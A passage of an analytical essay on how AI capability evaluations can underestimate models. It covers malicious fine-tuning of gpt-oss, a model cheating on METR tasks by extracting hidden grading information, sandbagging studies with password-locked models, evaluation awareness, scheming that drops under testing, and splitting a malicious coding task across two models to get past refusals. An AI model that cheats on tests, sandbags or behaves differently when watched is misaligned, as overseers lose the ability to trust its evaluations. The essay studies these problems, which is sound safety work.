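Che and colleagues found that this nearly held. The better of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute contributed prompt attacks that it kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65. On the original model, which was not one of the 65, the best prompt attack beat the best tampering attack by four percentage points. The pattern is useful, but a safety case that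 relied on it would need to allow for these exceptions.

All 65 versions also came from one small model that had the knowledge before the researchers suppressed it. The study is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning can restore a suppressed ability, but much weaker evidence about how far fine-tuning can raise a model above its original level, which is what a developer needs to know before publishing the weights.

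### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Developers of other open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but this is a poor measure of the risk from a model that anyone can retrain.

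The imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful answers. The attacker can also spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 hours. At the price Wei and colleagues paid, that would cost somewhat less than $9.5 million, so the imagined budget is presumably well below the top of the seven-figure range.

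Wallace and colleagues focused on biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's safety policy, because they thought the model was far from the threshold there and some extra training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to answer specialist biology questions while using a web browser. This training used OpenAI's own methods, along with data that a novice would have struggled to assemble.

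The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for this task. On four further tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

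The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored higher than other open models, though often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one internal test and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on another. On the SecureBio tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek, which also had a browser. Its lead was clearer on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, but gpt-oss was already ahead on that test before the malicious training.

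For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. The model improved slightly on these, within the margin of error, and remained below o3. Every model scored zero when it had to carry out a whole attack in a simulated network, unless it received hints.

The small improvement has several plausible explanations. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work on long tasks. Other methods, including training on examples from a stronger model, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge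 to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area. OpenAI also judged that publishing the weights was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Both conclusions supported its decision to publish them.

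### How strong is the gpt-oss result?

The study gave testers several advantages that attackers would lack, and its failure to find High capability is much better evidence than a high refusal rate would have been. But it tested only one training recipe, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their datasets were small and included no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software, and they used simple scaffolds. They also didn't continue the model's pre-training, the stage in which it absorbs most of its knowledge, on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

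OpenAI's o4-mini had about twice as much biology-related material in its training data, yet it did no better on biology than its general ability would predict. This suggests that attackers wouldn't gain much by putting the missing documents back, although a comparison between two different models isn't conclusive.

Wei and colleagues achieved a large gain for less than $36, while OpenAI's much more expensive effort produced almost no gain in cybersecurity. The difference is probably due largely to the starting points. An older coding model with an ordinary scaffold had plenty of room for improvement on high school challenges, whereas OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't use the gain from one study as the safety margin for another model.

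Another weakness is that the researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open models. Fine-tuning would presumably have made those models more capable too, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. This bias strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had. But nobody learned how dangerous the rivals could become. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one, a series of harmless-looking releases could reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

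The absolute claim depends heavily on o3. The reasoning is roughly that the fine-tuned model is below High because it scores no higher than o3, which is below High. This assumes that the tests rank models in order of their usefulness to an attacker, and that OpenAI was right to rate o3 below High, though o3 was already close to that threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

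METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or publish any other criteria. It also described its decisions as a "holistic process" that takes into account the available safeguards, among other things. If safeguards counted in o3's favour, o3 is a poor reference for an open model, because anyone with the open model's weights can remove its safeguards.

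The review was useful but narrow. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days were in scope. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release the model, or what would happen if a better-resourced organisation retrained it. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially improves the model for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from that version without paying for the improvements.

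Since the weights are public, anyone can try to beat OpenAI's result. One success at the High level would show that the ceiling is too low. A failure would add to the evidence for the ceiling only if the new team had tried something different or tried harder.

### How much effort is enough?

OpenAI could have spent longer on gpt-oss, and the score might have gone up again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough.

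A model's highest capability wouldn't mean much if testers could put unlimited effort into raising it. With enough data and computing power, a tester could turn a weak model into a strong one, but most of the new capability would come from those resources. An attacker who had them would hardly need the original model. Similarly, Wei and colleagues exclude outside help from their experiments because it would make it unclear whether the danger comes from the model or from the help.

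The alternative is to ask what an attacker with given resources could elicit from the model. Let B be an attacker's budget, which includes money, skill, data and time, and let E(m,B) be the highest capability anyone could elicit from model m within that budget. A larger budget never makes E smaller, because an attacker can leave part of it unused. So if testers find the true value of E(m,B*) for a budget B*, they have an upper bound for every attacker whose budget is no larger than B* in any respect.

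However, attackers can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. A microbiologist has far less money than OpenAI but may have better data on a particular organism. A hobbyist who downloads the weights may have years to work on them and may use methods invented after the developer ran its tests. *A Few Steps Further* sets no limit on the number of training steps its attacker can take. A defence that survives 16 steps may fail after 1,000, so a 16-step test supports only claims about attackers who take no more than 16 steps.

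Attackers may also get further by sharing what they learn. If a thousand people with small budgets do this, their effective budget may be closer to the group's total than to the average member's, and a developer who plans for a lone amateur could underestimate it.

Shah and colleagues also define elicitation in terms of an attacker. The aim is to find the score a model could reach with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would put in. They consider a stricter rule that would require testers to put in more effort than the attacker, adjusted for the quality of the effort. But they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources that could go to other safety work. They consider the appropriate amount of effort an open question.

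Their objection has some merit when a model is nowhere near a threshold, but it is less convincing when the developer plans to rely on the result as an upper limit. If testers only match the effort they expect from an attacker, one who is slightly more determined or luckier than expected can exceed that limit. The extra effort provides a safety margin, which is particularly important for open weights, where a mistake is permanent.

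Some company policies refer to the attacker's resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that calls for elicitation resources to be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The assessment gives this policy 75% for matching its methods to likely attackers, and says the policy needs more detail on the resources it assumes attackers have. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the testers met the standard. The gpt-oss study was more specific because it stated a budget, but only as "seven figures", which could mean anything from $1 million to almost $10 million.

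### When the score depends on how testers count cheating

Even with the budget fixed, testers have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits the kind of curve psychometricians use, treating longer tasks as harder. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

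GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, it submitted intermediate work containing hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes this as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, which the article puts at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. When METR discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work.

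The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a human eight hours or more. The model's results on these tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, so reclassifying a few results can change the estimate substantially. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative tasks.

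The usual rule of marking a cheating attempt as a failure is hard to defend when testers want an upper limit on capability, because cheating leaves open whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success is the cautious choice, but it gives a result far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Testers might therefore get a better measurement by prompting the model to work honestly, which is again a problem of elicitation.

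METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

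## Models that recognise tests or underperform on them

Better prompts and more attempts may not reveal a model's highest capability if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging is harder to spot than a refusal because a deliberately poor answer can pass for an honest attempt.

Sandbagging leads testers to set the capability ceiling, Ĉ(m), too low. If a model could solve 60% of a set of security exercises but deliberately solves only 20%, the testers set the ceiling 40 percentage points too low.

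Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, mainly undermines the rate bound. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its record in testing doesn't show how often it will cause harm in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness overlaps with underperformance, since a model that underperforms only on tests has to recognise them somehow. But a model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. A rate bound needs this invariance, and if the model has it, the bound can hold even when the model often recognises tests.

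### Models locked with a password

If a model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) of its own accord, nobody would know its true ability, so researchers couldn't use it to check whether a detection method works. Instead, they build password-locked models by training a capable model to perform well when its prompt contains a certain password and badly when it doesn't. The difference between its scores with and without the password shows how much capability the lock hides.

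In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one such model had to count the musical instruments in a list that also included a couch and some chairs. With the password, it correctly answered 11. Without the password, it worked through a similar list and answered 8. The much weaker model it had learned to imitate answered 6. Someone reading only the wrong answer would have little reason to think it was deliberate.

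### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic used locked models to see whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people built the models, and a blue team of similar size had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Ten models were split evenly between a practice round and a final. Each round had two sandbaggers and three harmless models. The blue team did fairly well in the practice round, when the red team made only a token effort.

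In the first of the final's two phases, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not retrain the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It recommended deploying only Cedar, which was a sandbagger, and wrongly suspected all three harmless models. One of those three was just a padded copy of a small model the team already had as a trusted reference, and the team gave a 95% chance that it was sandbagging.

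In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution raised its scores sharply, and the team's estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time before trying this training on the hacking exercises, the only test on which the other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed.

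| Method | Result in the final game |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Changing the prompt | Often raised harmless models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations | Gave a correct signal on Cedar, but also reacted to harmless habits of speech |
| Training on one correct solution to the same test | Restored both sandbaggers' performance (for Oak, only in analysis after the game), but sometimes improved harmless models too |
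| Training on other tests | Helped with Cedar's broad underperformance, but not with Oak's narrow one |
| Training the model not to refuse | Produced no gain in the sandbaggers |

The blue team's defeat is less damaging to a capability ceiling than it looks, because a developer can set a ceiling without knowing whether a model is sandbagging, as long as training removes the effect. If the training also improves an honest model, the measured ceiling will be somewhat too high, which errs on the side of caution. This may have happened with Oak, whose score rose by about 35 points after training on one solution, compared with 13 points when it received the password.

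Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tests for now, although this works only when testers have a correct solution.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that the game provides "no quantitative guarantees", because ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often a method works. For example, training on one solution restored the performance of both sandbaggers in the final, but a method that works on only half of such models would succeed on both a quarter of the time. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model.

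### Newer ways to unlock a model

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, unlock models without retraining them. They record a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and find the direction in which the two sets differ. While the model is working, they then replace each activation h with

h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

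where v is that direction and t\* is the typical position along it when the model is honest. The middle term removes the sandbagging position and the last term puts the honest one in its place.

Across eleven password-locked models, editing the activations to move them toward the honest position recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. In one model examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the activations about 60% of the way, then rose steeply. This suggests that the lock works rather like a switch, which may explain why weaker interventions failed in earlier studies.

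Le and colleagues also tried a less artificial kind of sandbagging. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation. The wording of this cue varied between prompts. The model scored 85% without the cue and 4% with it, and their method recovered about 99% of the gap.

The method recovered only 44% of the gap in a locked model that another team had built from Gemma, and it did not restore models whose training disrupts their activations again at every step. A direction that worked on one type of sandbagging didn't work on another.

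A more basic difficulty is that the method needs a few examples of the same model both answering honestly and sandbagging. Researchers can get these from a password-locked model because they have the password. The examples needn't cover dangerous topics, since a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But a model that sandbagged only on dangerous topics would presumably answer the science questions honestly, so testers would have no sandbagged answers to compare with the honest ones.

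In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to answer incorrectly. They found that attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, became less connected within their usual groups. Switching off the most affected heads recovered some of the lost performance and reduced honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

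Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging that developers induce from sandbagging that a model initiates, and nearly all of this evidence concerns the induced kind. Deliberately locked models may be easier to unlock because researchers add a fairly simple rule to a model whose skills are otherwise intact. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might decide what to do case by case, and Taylor and colleagues note that it could adapt to resist elicitation. But it might also be easier to detect if, unlike a locked model, it had to reason about whether to underperform and did so in writing that a monitor could read. So I would be wary of any safety case that applied the 94% figure to a model that sandbags on its own initiative.

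### How often models recognise tests

Evidence that models recognise tests is much easier to find than evidence that they deliberately underperform on them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic likewise reported that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

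Models don't always mention their awareness of being tested, so Anthropic also looks for it in their activations. Investigators review audit transcripts using interpretability tools, which help people read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

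These percentages can't be compared directly with the institute's 80%, because recognising a test is different from acting on that recognition. Even measures within one company can conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than recent models on one measure, while data from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite.

If testers knew how often a model recognised their tests, they could partly correct for it. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, and p the rate of harm. Then

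p(tests) = r × p(recognised) + (1 − r) × p(unrecognised).

In the worst case, the model never causes harm when it recognises a test. The rate of harm in unrecognised tests is then p(tests) / (1 − r), where p(tests) is the rate across all tests and r is the fraction the model recognises. If testers see harm in 1 of 10,000 tests and the model recognises 80% of the tests, the rate in unrecognised tests could be as high as 5 in 10,000. A summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, similarly argues that because internal measures showed awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios, behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable signal.

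But the correction assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use. The tests that offer the most tempting opportunities to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise, and the remaining tests may provide little evidence of how the model behaves when such an opportunity is real.

### What models do when they recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that special training reduced scheming from around 13% to 0.4% in models such as o3 and o4-mini. But according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers also showed that awareness of the tests caused some reduction in scheming, so part of the improvement may have occurred only because the models knew they were being tested.

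A small outside experiment suggests the same about a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than Opus 5.5 across peralice's benchmark, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. Its low cheating score on the benchmark may therefore partly reflect better recognition of traps, though the work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

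OpenAI found the opposite effect in a study of whether six models heeded warnings while they worked. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, and mentioned being in an evaluation far more often in the test.

Success seems to have depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. Still, the result means that developers can't assume that awareness of being tested makes a model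 look better than it is and correct for it with a fixed penalty. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

### Would the tests catch a misaligned model?

A clean test result is reassuring only to the extent that a misaligned model would probably have failed the test. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly because it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also noted some mild misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were similar ones nobody had found yet.

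Let M mean that the model is seriously misaligned, s the probability that the tests would catch such a model, and f the probability that they would wrongly flag a harmless one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model is misaligned after a clean result is

P(M | clean) = P(M)(1 − s) / [P(M)(1 − s) + (1 − P(M))(1 − f)].

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned and that f is 5%. Then 855 of the 900 harmless models pass. If the tests catch 90% of the misaligned models, only 10 of those pass, and the probability that a passing model is misaligned falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If the tests catch 20%, 80 misaligned models pass and the probability falls only to about 8.6%. If the tests catch 5%, they flag both kinds of model equally often and the probability stays at 10%.

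In the first phase of the auditing game, the blue team flagged every harmless model and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model that passed was the other sandbagger.

Running more tests raises s only if the tests don't all share a flaw, which was also the concern with DeepMind's inability case. If there is a 40% chance that a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave well, s can't exceed 60%. Evidence of a different kind could help, and the developers' case for confidence is strongest there.

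For Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that awareness of being tested had a "moderate effect" on alignment-related behaviour, Upstox reports, but it also pointed to better tests, interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot use. Researchers can check the effect fairly directly by suppressing a model's internal representation of being in a test and seeing what changes. In Mythos Preview, this made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had only limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with the suppression, Mythos Preview showed misaligned behaviour less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. This is evidence against a large hidden problem in Mythos Preview, provided the researchers suppressed the right representation.

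Developers also monitor models in use. Anthropic says it found no sandbagging when it monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company. It reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to get around restrictions or access services illegitimately to finish the user's task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. According to Infobae, the audits found models that had used other people's credentials or fabricated records, so audits can catch at least some serious misbehaviour.

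Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic now builds test scenarios from real internal transcripts and wants to keep arguments that don't depend on realistic tests. But the company concedes that models may recognise tests, and understand how people monitor them, better than its researchers believe. If so, monitoring and testing could share a weakness, and the absence of observed sandbagging would be weaker evidence that models don't sandbag.

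In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Outsiders may soon have better information about OpenAI's tests. The research organisation Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

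## Capability added after the test

Even if testers bring out everything a model can do, their result can go out of date. The model's performance depends partly on the computing power, software and data people give it, and these can improve while its weights stay the same.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call such improvements "non-model gains" because they don't come from pre-training or from the developer's standard training afterwards. They describe three kinds that already matter:

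- Inference gain comes from using more computing while the model works on a task.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, better prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data.

They expect robots, models that keep learning and the sheer spread of AI to add further gains in future.

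Testers can account for some of the capability added after the test by using more compute during it. But they can't try a scaffold that nobody has invented or data they aren't allowed to see, so their upper estimate of the model's capability needs a safety margin.

### More computing for each task

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may read and write during a task. A higher cap lets the model explore for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the cap affects models' performance in cyberattacks.

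AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons like METR's, but for an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. For the best models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, until it had at least 30 million tokens.

An attacker could easily afford this. In AISI's work with the security company Irregular, described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt under a 50-million-token cap cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Using a larger budget also takes no special skill, according to another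 AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few to show the most a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, and all ten were still improving at that limit. The threshold for "still improving" was low: a gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The models also found out whether they had succeeded, which a real attacker can't always do.

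The gains were much smaller on some other tasks. Nearly doubling the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, added only 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, increasing the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens made almost no difference. The average gain on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was about 12 points, but it varied widely between models, and the test had only 12 problems. AISI suggests that more compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

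Cheaper computing may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with spending on Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, but did not improve meaningfully on a defensive benchmark. There, the extra money often paid for more searches of security records after the agent had missed the key field. This is only one comparison, and better defensive scaffolds might change the result.

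Extra computing power also helps smaller models catch up with larger ones. Goemans, Altman and colleagues cite a technique that let a small version of the open model Qwen3 perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer may therefore need to retest a model that looked too weak to worry about.

### Scaffolds and tools

GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows, which Barnett and Thiergart cite, was a systems gain, since only the scaffold changed.

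To compare gains like this across tasks, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into extra training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a new tool raises its score. If reaching that score without the tool would take training compute C′, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

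A gain of 5 means a technique improved a model's benchmark performance as much as training it with five times the compute would have. Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and many were above 20. For instance, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used more than 20 times as much training compute.

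Fine-tuning a model to use the techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although some techniques made the model up to a few hundred times more expensive to run.

Davidson and colleagues took their estimates from other people's papers and don't have high confidence in each one. Training with more compute also usually makes a model better at everything, whereas a tool such as a calculator can raise its score on one benchmark without helping it much to write an exploit.

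More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models play unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses, the scaffolds used in testing. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

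| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the change of harness added 36 percentage points. A tester who measured 62.7% and allowed a margin of 30 points would have set the ceiling too low. The higher score also cost less, so a spending limit wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

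Both harnesses were available when ARC Prize published these results, but an earlier OpenAI model had scored higher after its official test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran its own test with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised old material, and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted that general-purpose settings available to all customers are fair.

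Skill at these games isn't dangerous, and the games have fixed rules and well-defined goals, unlike most of the real world. But scaffolds have also mattered in real security work. Goemans, Altman and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for an espionage campaign. Building such a scaffold takes expertise, but once somebody publishes the design, others can copy it.

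### Restricted assets, robots and continual learning

Asset gains are the hardest to measure because the people who hold the assets keep them secret. A government might combine a model with undisclosed software flaws, data on non-public pathogens or knowledge of nuclear physics. Goemans, Altman and colleagues think the effect could be large and cite Davidson and colleagues' finding that specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

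However, the largest gains in that earlier survey were in mathematics and instruction following, and they are weak evidence about what a model could do with classified weapons data. But few actors have such data, so a developer can still establish an upper bound on what the model could do for everyone else.

Embodiment means giving a model sensors and a body. When a model controls a robot, a wrong answer can cause a physical accident, and text-only testing wouldn't have measured how well the model controls a robot arm.

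With continual learning, a model's weights change while people use it, so the model in use gradually becomes different from the one that was tested. It could acquire new skills, or lose its safety training by accident or because a user fed it harmful data. Most language models don't yet work this way, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

Diffusion is the combined effect of many deployments. If most banks relied on the same model, for example, they might all make the same mistake on the same day, even if no single deployment exceeded its capability ceiling. Adding up the expected harm from each deployment separately would then underestimate the total, because the failures make one another worse.

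### Combinations of models

The release of one model can also let an attacker do more with another. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by trying to produce code with deliberate security flaws. They used 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class, each with three possible flaws.

Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest models, refused to write the flawed code. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, usually complied but rarely wrote a working program. So the researchers asked Opus for a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, and then had Llama add the flaw.

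Opus and Llama together succeeded 43% of the time. Alone, Opus never succeeded, and Llama succeeded 2% of the time from a single prompt and 3% when it did both steps itself. Splitting the task therefore helped very little unless each model did the part it was suited to.

Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B gained only six points from Opus and nothing from Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. GPT-4 also judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, so the exact percentages depend on its accuracy.

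The researchers also automated the splitting of tasks that people find hard to divide. The weak model generated harmless problems related to the malicious task, the strong model solved them, and the weak model then used the solutions as examples. Since the strong model received only harmless requests, better refusal training wouldn't have stopped it from helping.

This experiment counts more against relying on safeguards than against relying on a capability ceiling. Opus could clearly write good code, and a helpful-only version of it could probably have added the flaws without Llama. Testers who measured the helpful-only version would have seen the danger.

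A ceiling would fail if two models with different skills could together do something that neither could do alone, even with its refusals removed. For example, a general model might be good at planning experiments while a specialist model is good at designing proteins. Testing each model separately would miss what they could do together. A developer who releases a model when 50 others are available already has 50 pairs to consider, and each later release adds another. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model as long as it is in use.

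### Is progress in the base model more important?

One objection is that capability gains after the test are small compared with the gains from training better models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues discuss this objection and concede that many famous scaffolds, including Big Sleep, relied on models at or near the frontier, so the model still limits what the scaffold can achieve.

Good evidence supports the objection. In AISI's multi-step attack study, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, nearly a sixfold increase. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's settings added about 31 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but moving from Sol to Astra within the Standard harness added 55. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from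 a harness, not the model* points out that widely repeated comparisons of 7.8% with 99.9% mixed up the effect of the settings with that of the model.

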